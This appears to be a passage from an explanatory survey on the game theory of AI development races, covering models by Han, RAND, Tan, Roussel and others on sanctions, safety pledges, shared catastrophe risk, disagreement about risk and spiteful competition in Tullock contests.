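Han and colleagues study such penalties in the AI race model that the 2026 experiments later adopted. They simulate a population of 100 developers, who race in pairs and tend to copy others who earn more. Each developer is always safe, always unsafe, or safe until its rival is unsafe. In the short version of the race, a safe developer needs 100 rounds to finish and an unsafe one needs $100/s$, where $s$ is its speed. The winner gets a prize of 10,000, which is far larger than the benefit of 4 that the market pays each round. The risk of a setback for an always-unsafe developer is $p_r$.

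Two unsafe developers finish $s$ times as fast as two safe ones, but keep their winnings only with probability $1 - p_r$. Han and colleagues measure payoffs per round, so safety is better for both developers if $p_r$ is above $1 - 1/s$. But an unsafe developer also beats every safe one it meets, and copying favours safety only if $p_r$ is above $1 - 1/(3s)$. At $s = 1.5$, this gives three zones:

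| Risk of a setback | What pays developers more, if all do it | What spreads by copying | Name of the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 33% | unsafe | unsafe | innovation |
| 33% to 78% | safe | unsafe | dilemma |
| above 78% | safe | safe | compliance |

A penalty for unsafe development therefore benefits developers as a group only in the dilemma zone. In the innovation zone, it holds back development that would have given them a higher payoff, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation.

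The innovation zone depends heavily on counting payoffs per round. Counting them this way makes sense if a developer that finishes early can start another race for an equally large prize. If there is only one prize and the payoff is the total for the whole race, two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones at any risk above 1 percent, so the zone almost disappears. The calculation also leaves out harm to the public, so a penalty that is over-regulation for the developers may still benefit everyone else.

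In the short race, the chance that monitors expose an unsafe developer hardly matters, because an exposed developer loses only one round's benefit. In a race of a million rounds, that benefit matters more than the distant prize. Suppose monitors expose unsafe developers half the time and the risk of a setback is 20 percent. By the formulas of Han and colleagues, two unsafe developers then average a payoff of 1.20 per round and two safe ones 1.00, yet copying favours safety. If monitors exposed unsafe developers only 10 percent of the time, unsafe development would spread and the developers would average 1.58, so less monitoring would make them better off.

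In their 2020 paper, Han and colleagues let developers punish one another. A punisher always develops safely, and if its rival was unsafe in the previous round, it slows the rival down but also loses some speed itself. It might do this by reporting the rival to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to collaborate. In the dilemma zone, this greatly reduces unsafe development when the punishment slows the punisher a little and its target a lot. A sanction that slows both sides equally can also help if it is strong enough. In the extreme case, neither developer ever finishes the race, and safety prevails in the whole dilemma zone.

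Sanctions cause over-regulation when they are too efficient. Suppose a punisher slows itself from 1 to 0.7 in order to slow its unsafe rival from 1.5 to 0.5. The punisher then wins the race. Because punishing helps them win, such punishers can spread even when the risk of a setback is low.

Developers can also reward safe rivals by giving up some of their own speed to help them go faster, for instance by sharing staff or knowledge. Rewarders remain rare, since safe developers that accept help without giving any always do better. They still help safety to spread if the rival gains more speed than the rewarder loses. In the dilemma zone, rewards usually reduce unsafe development less than sanctions do, though they can reduce it more when the rewarder gives up a lot of speed and the rival gains much more. In the innovation zone, rewards don't reduce unsafe development. Han and colleagues conclude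 that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how large the risk is, and that sanctions may work better when the risk is known to be high.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes sanctions only for broken promises. Before a race, two developers can pledge to be safe, and the pledge binds them only if both make it. If one developer breaks the pledge, its rival or an outside institution slows the violator down. A developer that never pledged can be unsafe without punishment, but its rival will then be unsafe too. In the simulations, pledges reduce unsafe development in the dilemma zone more than punishment alone does, and they avoid over-regulation in the innovation zone.

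The running example shows why developers might accept such an arrangement. Two developers that would otherwise get 0.40 each can get 0.50 each by signing a contract that fines any racer 0.20. If one refuses to sign, the other is no worse off for having offered. But in a Deadlock neither would sign, so pledges can't protect the public from a race that both developers want.

Two features of real markets could change these results. Cimpeanu and colleagues find much less unsafe development at almost all levels of speed and risk when a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that most existing models assume a winner-takes-all race, but advanced AI might leave room for several successful products. If the prize for coming first were smaller, the benefits and penalties along the way would matter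 more.

### Who would carry out the threat

Fining every racer requires an authority over all the developers, and that authority needs a reason to act. In *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), regulators are players with payoffs, and regulation can work if governments reward regulators that do their job well and the job doesn't cost too much. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) includes a reward for catching unsafe developers and the costs of audits and punishment. But a regulator that earns its reward only by catching someone has less reason to keep auditing once every developer is safe.

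A contract between developers more naturally punishes a lone racer, because a developer that kept its promise can claim damages from one that broke it. If a lone racer pays 0.10 to the state, the game is a stag hunt. If it pays the 0.10 to its restrained rival instead, the rival gets 0.433, more than the 0.40 it would get by racing too, so restraint becomes dominant. The threat of a claim is also credible, because the injured developer profits from making it. All this assumes that competition law allows rivals to agree to slow down.

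Without a court or regulator to impose fines, a developer can still retaliate by racing as well. Suppose it discovers a rival's secret race early enough that retaliating brings both payoffs down to 0.40. The rival gets 0.40 if it is discovered and 0.567 if it isn't, while restraint would have given it a certain 0.50. It is therefore better off restraining itself if the chance of discovery is above 40 percent.

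*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same reasoning to two countries that agree to pause AI development. In its example, which also uses invented payoffs, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one advances secretly and the other doesn't notice in time, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. A 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to deter a secret advance, although a country that tried it anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Monitoring must also use up less than the 1.5 that each country gains from the agreement. It uses about 0.86 at the start of the pause, so neither country would join if it used twice as much.

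Detection deters violations only if a response follows. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, leaves open what should happen after a violation is detected. Gan proposes that the other country resume development. This threat is credible because racing would give that country a payoff of 1.0, while waiting would give it only 0.6. But the threat does not deter a country that expects a race anyway, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium even after both countries have signed an agreement and paid for monitoring.

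A penalty that applies only when both race would make this kind of retaliation less credible. In the running example without fines, a developer that discovers its rival racing gets 0.40 if it races too and 0.333 if it doesn't. With a fine of 0.20 whenever both race, retaliating would yield only 0.20, so a rival that has already started racing has little reason to expect retaliation.

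## How a shared risk of disaster changes the equilibrium

A fine hurts only the developer that races, but a disaster caused by a dangerous AI system may also ruin its careful rival. Economists would call this a shared hazard. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, by contrast, a setback wipes out only the unsafe company's earnings. Under a shared hazard, a developer whose rival is already racing can't escape disaster by holding back.

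### Four games from two probabilities

Return to the running example, but set the cost of racing to zero, so that only disaster can deter anyone. Disaster has probability $d_1$ if one developer races, $d_2$ if both race, and zero if neither does. It leaves both with nothing. Each developer's payoff is therefore its share of the prize multiplied by the probability that no disaster happens:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
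|---|---|---|
| **Developer restrains** | $\frac{1}{2}$ | $\frac{1}{3}(1-d_1)$ |
| **Developer races** | $\frac{2}{3}(1-d_1)$ | $\frac{1}{2}(1-d_2)$ |

If the rival restrains, racing is the best reply when $\frac{2}{3}(1-d_1)$ is more than $\frac{1}{2}$, which means that $d_1$ is below 1/4. If the rival races, racing is the best reply when

$$1-d_2 > \tfrac{2}{3}(1-d_1)$$

A second racer is deterred only if joining would cut the chance of avoiding disaster by more than a third. The two conditions are separate, so four games are possible. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate each one.

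| $d_1$ | $d_2$ | Race alone | Both restrain | Both race | Restrain alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.30 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 30% | 40% | 0.467 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.233 | stag hunt |
| 10% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.30 | Chicken |
| 30% | 60% | 0.467 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.233 | restraint is dominant |

Suppose the probability of disaster is 10 percent if one developer races and 30 percent if both do. A developer then gains 0.10 by racing against a restrained rival and 0.05 by racing against one that races. Both therefore race, and each has an expected payoff of 0.35 instead of the 0.50 it would have if both showed restraint.

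If the risk of disaster is 30 percent when one developer races and 40 percent when both do, the larger share from racing alone is not worth the added risk, so neither developer wants to start. But if one does start, the other's expected payoff is 0.30 if it joins in and 0.233 if it stays out. A developer therefore does better by holding back if it is at least 67 percent sure that its rival will too.

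Suppose the probability of disaster is 10 percent if one developer races and 50 percent if both do, so that each prefers to race only if the other holds back. If neither can commit to racing first and both choose at random, each races with probability two thirds in equilibrium. The overall probability of disaster is then 27 percent, compared with 10 percent when exactly one developer races.

At 30 and 60 percent, each developer restrains whatever the other does, and nobody needs an agreement.

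Any racing cost adds to the deterrent. With the earlier cost of 0.10, racing alone becomes unprofitable once $d_1$ exceeds 10 percent instead of 25. Both thresholds assume that disaster is no worse for a developer than losing its whole share of the market. If disaster also brings each developer an extra loss of 1, equal to the entire prize, the threshold without a racing cost falls from 25 percent to 10 percent. If the extra loss is 10, it falls to about 1.6 percent.

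### When a second racer adds no risk

How $d_2$ compares with $d_1$ depends on what causes the disaster. Suppose each developer that races has an independent probability $d$ of causing one. If both race, the chance of avoiding disaster is $(1-d)^2$. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if $d$ is below 25 percent and a stag hunt if $d$ is between 25 and 33 percent. Above 33 percent, restraint is the dominant strategy.

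At the other extreme, one racer creates the whole hazard. For example, a certain kind of AI system might escape human control, and building it twice might be no more dangerous than building it once. Then $d_1 = d_2 = d$, and a developer facing a racing rival expects $\frac{1}{2}(1-d)$ from racing and $\frac{1}{3}(1-d)$ from restraint. Racing is better unless disaster is certain. Mutual racing is therefore an equilibrium at every level of risk, because a developer that restrains itself alone gives up part of the prize without making anyone safer.

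Still, it becomes a fragile equilibrium as the risk rises. Above 25 percent the game is a stag hunt, and a developer should restrain if it thinks its rival will do so with a probability of more than $(1-d)/(3d)$:

| Risk of disaster if anyone races | Confidence in the rival needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| 25% | 100% |
| 30% | 78% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 75% | 11% |
| 90% | 4% |

At a 90 percent risk of disaster, two developers could still race, but only if each were almost certain that the other would.

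*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) makes the same comparison for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which then designs a better one, and so on. Each of two players can start such a process, gaining 1 from its own and nothing from the other's. Each process does expected damage $r$ to both players. If the damage adds up, starting changes a player's payoff by $1 - r$ whatever the other does, so starting is dominant if $r < 1$ and restraint is dominant if $r > 1$. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if $r$ is between 0.5 and 1, but if $r < 0.5$, both players are better off if both start than if neither does. If the damage doesn't add up, the game is a stag hunt when $r > 1$. Conitzer suspects that reality is somewhere between these two cases.

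Conitzer illustrates this with a house whose two tenants both like candles. The house may be so flammable that a single candle would burn it down. Neither tenant would light one if they lived there alone, but if the neighbour's candles are already burning, each might as well enjoy their own. Conitzer's best guess is that sensible people would end up in this equilibrium out of habit. The tenants used to light tiny, harmless candles, and each still expects the other to light one even though only large candles are now on sale.

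The finance researcher David Tan gives a bleaker account. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states that could each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. The first to deploy, the leader, pays a cost $I$. With probability $\pi$ the system is safe and yields a value $V$, of which the other state, the follower, gets a share $S$. Otherwise both suffer a loss $D$. The leader and the follower therefore expect

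$$L = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad F = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

The term with $D$ is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. With invented values of $V = 1$, $\pi = 0.5$, $D = 10$, $I = 0.1$ and $S = 0$, leading is worth −4.6 and following −5, so each state would rather lead, although both would get 0 if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region", and shows that it widens as $D$ grows.

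The result depends on leaving mutual restraint out of the comparison. Tan defends this by assuming that the race is already under way, so a state that waits should expect its rival to deploy. If both states could credibly commit to waiting, $D$ would no longer cancel out. Giving the follower a share of the benefits would also weaken the incentive to go first, and with the numbers above, a share of at least 40 percent would remove it.

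### The RAND model of two countries

The best-known version of this argument is *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon 2025), published by RAND, an American policy research organisation. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risks. The country that develops AGI first receives $A$ and the other receives $B$. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability $x < 1/2$. If either country accelerates, both suffer harm $c$, which represents misuse, loss of control over the AI, or war between great powers.

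One country's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country at baseline** | $0.5A + 0.5B$ | $xA + (1-x)B - c$ |
| **Country accelerates** | $(1-x)A + xB - c$ | $0.5A + 0.5B - c$ |

Against a rival at baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to $1-x$, and it also triggers the cost. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

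$$(0.5-x)(A-B) > c$$

If $c$ is larger than the left side, the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with the same payoff ranking as a stag hunt. Setting $A = 1$, $B = 0$ and $x = 1/3$ reproduces the shares of the running example and puts the boundary at $c = 1/6$. This is equivalent to the earlier threshold, because a 25 percent risk of losing a two-thirds share is an expected loss of 1/6.

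The report's title describes only one of the two cases. Abraham and colleagues locate the boundary between the games but assign no values to $A$, $B$, $x$ or $c$, so they don't show which side of it the United States and China are on, or how often either game would arise.

In their model, the expected cost of disaster is the same whether one country accelerates or both do ($d_1 = d_2$). A country whose rival accelerates bears that cost whatever it does, so restraint can never be dominant for any value of $c$. They also consider Chicken, but judge the conditions for it unrealistic. As long as coming first pays more than coming second, Chicken requires both that a careful country be more likely to win and that disaster be beneficial. They acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one. Suppose the expected cost is 0.05 if one country accelerates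 and 0.30 if both do. With the boundary at 1/6, the game becomes Chicken, because a country would accelerate alone at a cost of 0.05 but would not join a rival when doing so adds 0.25.

A second version of the model spreads the race over many rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability $p$, and the countries collect returns from ordinary progress in AI. Let $C$ be a country's return when both stay at baseline and $F$ its return when it alone accelerates. If each country must choose one pace for the whole race, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

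$$\frac{1-p}{p}\big[(0.5-x)(A-B) - c\big] < C - F$$

Small commercial gains from racing can add up here. If $p$ is 0.9, AGI takes ten rounds on average, nine of which bring ordinary returns. An extra return of 0.05 per round from racing alone is then worth 0.45, and the disaster cost needed to support restraint rises from 0.17 to 0.62. If ordinary returns are higher under restraint, even a cost below 0.17 may be enough. (The hazard itself stays fixed in this model. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), it grows as capability outruns safety.)

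### When a pause serves each state's own interest

The two countries in the RAND model are equally strong. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and ask when a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would be in each state's own interest. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

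A frontrunner state leads a laggard state by a capability gap $\Delta$, and each can race or pause. If a state wins safely, it gets 1 and the loser gets $1-W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage. If the AI is uncontrolled, each state loses $C$. The outcome is certain to be safe if the winner paused, and safe with probability $s = 0.85$ if it raced. The 15 percent risk draws on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely.

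If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma}}$$

This is Hirshleifer's difference form, with $\sigma$ as the inverse of his $k$. Racing against a state that pauses changes the odds as much as 0.15 of extra capability would. In the formula, one of the states always wins, so $\sigma$ measures how much luck affects which state wins. Roussel and colleagues instead describe $\sigma$ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

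Write $\ell$ for a state's probability of losing when both make the same choice, and $B$ for $(1-s)/\sigma$. A state prefers to pause, given that its rival pauses, if

$$C \geq \frac{W}{1-s}\,(1-e^{-B})\,\ell - 1$$

and it prefers to pause even though its rival races if

$$C \geq \frac{sW}{1-s}\,(e^{B}-1)\,\ell - 1$$

A state that is likely to lose has more to gain from racing, so both thresholds are higher for the laggard. With $W = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the formulas give these outcomes:

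| Capability gap | Both race | Both race or both pause | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $C$ below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

At parity, a stable pause becomes possible once an uncontrolled AI is 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, but a race remains possible until it is almost nine times as bad. With a gap of 0.2, the frontrunner is so likely to win that it can be careful. The laggard has a real chance only if it cuts corners, which it does until $C$ reaches 3.6. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion".

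A smaller prize makes pausing easier. At parity, lowering $W$ from 1 to 0.7 reduces the two thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Increasing the role of luck by doubling $\sigma$ to 0.2 reduces them even further, to 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then does less to improve a state's odds.

In this model, unlike those of Tan and RAND, the prospect of a bad enough disaster can end the race, because a state that "pauses" can still win. At parity with $\sigma = 0.1$, a state that pauses while its rival races wins 18 percent of the time, and its victory is safe. Pausing lowers the risk of disaster from 15 to about 12 percent. If disaster is bad enough, that reduction is worth more to the state than the better odds of winning it would get by racing. "Pausing" here is therefore more like slow, perfectly safe development than a ban. Under a real ban, a state that complied would have no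 chance of winning, and its restraint would not make a racing rival any safer.

Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, though they think it is growing. As evidence they cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park and the new national AI safety institutes. These suggest that worry has increased, but they don't measure how much any government fears disaster compared with falling behind, which is what $C$ represents.

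### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who say that nobody can stop the race usually describe a prisoner's dilemma. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) applies that structure to AI governance. Abraham and colleagues make a more conditional argument, but they too expect incentives to favour acceleration until countries build ways to coordinate around a common understanding of the risks.

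Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between states to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. They start from two beliefs held by advocates of racing, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. If so, a rival would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded. An AI able to overpower the armies of great powers would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Even an AI that stayed under control would give whoever controlled it enough power to overturn a democracy. On these assumptions, a state would rather see nobody build superintelligence than build it alone.

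In the terms used above, they are arguing that $d_1$ is high. But their claim that any non-negligible probability of these dangers is enough goes too far. The risk has to outweigh the advantage of racing alone, and in the running example a 10 percent risk doesn't. Their illustrative payoffs assume that it does, since mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and racing alone is worth only 2. Mutual racing is worth 1, and restraining while the rival races is worth 0, so a state with these payoffs should restrain even if it sees only a 12 percent chance that its rival will.

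In another of their examples, the United States puts the risk of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10 percent. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. The United States therefore builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent confident that China would not build one either.

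*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, turns the dispute into a formula. Winning with a controllable AI is worth $W$, losing to one costs the same amount, and a disaster costs everyone $D$. If nobody builds, everyone gets zero. With a probability of disaster $q$, building alone is worth $(1-q)W - qD$, so the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at

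$$q = \frac{W}{W+D}$$

If disaster is as bad as winning is good, the boundary is 50 percent. It falls to 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The essay partly replies to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 percent.

The cost of losing doesn't appear in the formula, because a developer whose rival restrains has nobody to lose to. The essay correctly concludes that fear of losing can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but the same fear means a developer must be more confident that its rival will restrain before it does so itself. With $W = 1$, $D = 9$ and $q = 20$ percent, it needs to be 44 percent sure if losing costs 1, and 71 percent sure if losing costs 5.

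The ratio of $D$ to $W$ is also open to dispute. A reader's reply to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* points out that an individual leader might hope that superintelligence will cure ageing. Winning quickly could then let that leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying in a few decades, and disaster might not seem nine times as bad as that is good.

In both the essay and the RAND model, a second racer adds no risk, so racing is always the best reply to racing. Neither settles whether a lone racer risks more than it gains. The race is a trust dilemma only if both players believe that it does, and a prisoner's dilemma only if both believe that it does not. If a losing developer's AI could also cause a disaster, $d_2$ would be higher than $d_1$ and restraint might be dominant, as the essay's author acknowledges in the discussion below the essay.

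The decisive advantage may be unattainable. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that an AI could be able to wreck civilisation but unable to give one country lasting control over the others. That would shrink the prize without reducing the risk of disaster, which makes the game more likely to be a trust dilemma.

What a treaty needs depends on whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, it needs penalties, because each side would cheat even if it were certain that the other complied. Proof of compliance is enough in a stag hunt. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that any such treaty would be unstable, since a country could break out and reach superintelligence first. But neither side has a reason to break out if both believe that the danger of racing alone outweighs the prize, though each also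 has to believe that the other sees it this way.

### When rivals disagree about the risk

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risks identically, and Roussel and colleagues give both states the same $C$. Real developers disagree, and a single optimist can be enough to start a race. Suppose one developer puts the risk of disaster at 10 percent and the other at 40 percent, and both think that a second racer adds no further risk. Racing is dominant for the optimist. The pessimist would restrain itself if its rival did, but because it expects the optimist to race, it does better to race too. By its own estimate, it then gets 0.30 instead of the 0.50 it would get under mutual restraint.

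The result is different if both believe that a second racer increases the risk of disaster. Let the optimist's estimates of $d_1$ and $d_2$ be 10 and 30 percent, and the pessimist's 30 and 60 percent. The pessimist now restrains whatever the optimist does. The optimist races alone and expects 0.60, so it won't sign an agreement that would give it 0.50. The pessimist might threaten to race unless the optimist signs, but by its own estimate racing would lower its payoff from 0.233 to 0.20, so the threat isn't credible. The pessimist could offer money instead. The optimist would accept anything above 0.10 to restrain, and the pessimist would pay up to 0.267.

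Disagreement about whose AI is safer has a stranger effect. In Tan's model, a state that believes its own system is safe with probability $\pi_{self}$ and its rival's with probability $\pi_{rival}$ values leading over following, when the follower gets no share, at

$$\pi_{self}V - I + D(\pi_{self} - \pi_{rival})$$

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". With the earlier numbers, a state that considers both systems 50 percent safe gains 0.4 by going first. If it thinks its own is 60 percent safe, it gains 1.5, and it gains more the worse the disaster would be. Two developers can each believe their own system is safer, although at least one must be wrong. Warnings about catastrophe would then make both more eager to be first. But each still expects to lose 3.5 by going first and nothing if neither deploys, so both would prefer an agreement not to deploy if they trusted it.

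Sharing evidence about the risk could reduce such disagreements, but a rival's warnings are hard to trust, because a developer that is behind would benefit from frightening the leader into slowing down. Decision-makers may also weigh the outcomes differently from everyone else. An essay in Time observed that it may hardly matter to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, while investors and researchers seeking fame and fortune might care a great deal. The more a developer cares about beating its rival, the less a shared disaster deters it, because the disaster would harm the rival too.

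## Relative and absolute gains

The developers so far have wanted a lead only for the profit from a larger share of a fixed market. A developer might also value earning more than its rival in itself, and accept a smaller profit if the rival lost even more. Alternatively, the market might grow as better AI systems attract new customers, in which case a developer can gain by racing without taking anything from anyone.

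Two developers could end up racing in any of these situations. The situations differ in how well a fine or the risk of disaster deters the developers, and in whether the developers would want an agreement to slow down.

### When a developer wants to out-earn its rival

Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the two developers' profits. A developer with a relative payoff tries to maximise

$$U_1 = \pi_1 - w\,\pi_2$$

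The developer's payoff is its own profit minus $w$ times its rival's profit, where $w$ is the relative weight. At $w = 0$ the developer cares only about its own profit, and at $w = 1$ it cares only about the difference between the two profits.

In the running example, which uses an invented prize of 1 and racing cost of 0.10, racing moves a sixth of the prize from the rival to the developer. A self-interested developer values this transfer at 1/6, while a developer with a relative payoff also counts the rival's loss as a gain, with weight $w$, and so values it at $(1+w)/6$. The rival's spending doesn't affect the choice, because the developer can't change it.

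| Relative weight $w$ | Net gain from racing | Racing cost that would deter it | Gain to each from mutual restraint over mutual racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.067 | 0.167 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.250 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.233 | 0.333 | 0 |

The gains are in units of $U$, so they include the weight each developer places on its rival's profit. As $w$ rises, racing becomes more tempting and an agreement less attractive, which also makes restraint harder to sustain when the same developers meet repeatedly. At $w = 1$, racing is still dominant, but the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma because each developer scores zero whether both race or both restrain. Neither has a reason to sign an agreement, even though each would earn 0.50 in money under mutual restraint and only 0.40 under mutual racing.

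Who receives a fine also starts to matter. If every racer pays the state, a fine has to exceed 0.233 to deter a developer with $w = 1$. If a lone racer pays its restrained rival instead, the fine only has to exceed 0.117, because such a developer counts its rival's gain as an equal loss to itself, on top of the payment.

Now let the developers choose any level of effort, at a cost of 1 per unit, with decisiveness at 1. The rival's share is one minus the developer's own, so

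$$U_1 = (1+w)V\,\frac{x_1}{x_1+x_2} - x_1 + w x_2 - wV$$

The developer doesn't control the last two terms. The rest is the ordinary contest with a prize of $(1+w)V$ instead of $V$, and the equilibrium effort is therefore

$$x = \frac{(1+w)V}{4}$$

At $w = 0$, each contestant spends the standard $V/4$. At $w = 1$, each spends $V/2$, so together they spend the whole prize and neither makes a profit.

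Milchtaich and Zahojay (2023), in *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest*, get the same result but reverse the sign of the weight, so a positive number means altruism. In their model, spite always lowers the players' material payoffs, even if their costs differ. But in Cournot competition, where firms choose how much to produce, a little mutual altruism can leave both firms worse off.

The finding that spiteful players spend the whole prize depends on how cost rises with effort. If cost rises with the square of effort, Milchtaich and Zahojay's formula implies that two players with $w = 1$ spend only half the prize.

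One spiteful developer is enough to lower both developers' profits. Suppose the prize is 1 and one developer has $w = 1$ while the other cares only about its own profit. The spiteful developer spends 0.444 and the other spends 0.222. Their profits are 0.222 and 0.111, compared with 0.25 each if neither were spiteful. The spiteful developer gives up 0.028 in profit to reduce its rival's by 0.139.

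A developer with $w = 1$ spends exactly as much as a self-interested one whose prize is twice as large, so an outsider can't identify the motive from spending alone. But the two developers respond very differently to a shared disaster.

### What the relative weight does to the fear of disaster

Set the racing cost to zero again, and let $d_1$ be the probability of a shared disaster if only one developer races. Racing alone then beats mutual restraint when

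$$(1-d_1)\left(\frac{2}{3}-\frac{w}{3}\right) > \frac{1-w}{2}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad d_1 < \frac{1+w}{2(2-w)}$$

For a self-interested developer, the limit is 25 percent, whatever the size of the prize. It rises to 50 percent at $w = 0.5$ and to 100 percent at $w = 1$, where no risk short of certainty deters a developer from racing alone. Such a developer cares only about the difference between the two developers' payoffs, and a loss that strikes both leaves that difference unchanged.

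With a weight of $w = 0.5$, the four pairs of shared-risk probabilities that earlier gave a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt, Chicken and dominant restraint all give a prisoner's dilemma. In the pair that gave dominant restraint, the risk is 30 percent if one developer races and 60 percent if both do. Racing alone is now worth 0.35, against 0.25 for mutual restraint, and joining a rival that already races is worth 0.10, against zero for staying behind. Above $w = 0.5$, staying behind is worth less than zero, so a developer would rather see both ruined than trail its rival.

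A disaster could also cost each developer more than its share of the market. Here is the risk needed to stop a lone racer if disaster brings each developer an additional loss, measured in units of the prize:

| Relative weight $w$ | No extra loss | Extra loss of 1 | Extra loss of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 10% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 4.5% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 68% | 23% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

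In the extreme case in the bottom row, a developer with $w = 1$ is indifferent between both companies flourishing and everyone at both companies dying. Anyone who models payoffs purely as a difference therefore assumes from the start that shared catastrophe deters nobody. Almost nobody is like this. With a weight of 0.9, a terrible disaster is a real deterrent, though a far weaker one than for a self-interested developer.

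(The disaster also cancels out in Tan's model, but there each state cares only about its own outcome.)

People can mind a rival's success without being malicious. Milchtaich and Zahojay mention that a competitor's win may do harm beyond the contest itself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a moral version of the argument for racing, which depends on one country's victory being much better for the world than another's. A developer that believes this about itself counts its rival's success as a loss, but it has no reason to welcome the rival's ruin. Suppose it gives a weight of 1 to the rival's share and counts its own extra loss of 10 in full. A risk of 3.2 percent is then enough to stop it from racing alone, whereas no risk short of certainty would stop a purely spiteful developer. The belief that its own victory would be better for the world can justify more effort in an ordinary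 contest, but does little to justify a substantial risk of killing everyone.

### How selection produces spite

Companies can behave spitefully even if nobody in them wants to. If managers simply copy whichever competitor has earned the most, or investors move their money to it, the strategies that spread are the ones that do well relative to competitors.

Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if a newcomer using a different one can't do better than those who use it. In 1988 the economist Mark Schaffer adapted the idea to small populations. A newcomer to a small population can do better than the others by lowering their payoffs, even if it also lowers its own, whereas in a huge population it would have almost no effect on them.

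Let $n$ companies compete in a single contest with decisiveness 1. All but one make effort $x$, and the newcomer makes effort $y$. The newcomer's profit minus that of each of the others is

$$\frac{V(y-x)}{y+(n-1)x} - (y-x)$$

This is zero if the newcomer copies everyone else. For $x$ to be stable, a slightly different effort mustn't make it positive, which requires $V/(nx) = 1$ and therefore

$$x = \frac{V}{n}$$

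The Nash equilibrium effort was $(n-1)V/n^2$.

| Companies | Effort of each in Nash equilibrium | Evolutionarily stable effort | Excess over Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 V | 0.50 V | 100% |
| 3 | 0.22 V | 0.33 V | 50% |
| 5 | 0.16 V | 0.20 V | 25% |
| 10 | 0.09 V | 0.10 V | 11% |

Two companies under selection act as if each had $w = 1$. With $n$ companies, each acts as if it subtracted $1/(n-1)$ of every rival's profit, so its spite towards any one rival decreases as $n$ grows. Together the companies spend the entire prize, however many there are. The excess over Nash equilibrium spending shrinks as $n$ grows because companies in Nash equilibrium already spend nearly the entire prize when $n$ is large.

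*Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests* (Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov, 2003) shows that evolutionarily stable behaviour exists in these contests and that it can lead contestants to spend more in total than the prize is worth. With decisiveness $r$, the calculation above gives an effort of $rV/n$ each, provided $r$ is no greater than $n/(n-1)$. At $r = 1.5$, two companies each spend $0.75V$ and win half the prize on average, so each loses $0.25V$. If one dropped out, it would avoid this loss, but its rival would win the whole prize and make a profit of $0.25V$. Selection of this kind favours companies that do better than their rivals, so it works against dropping out.

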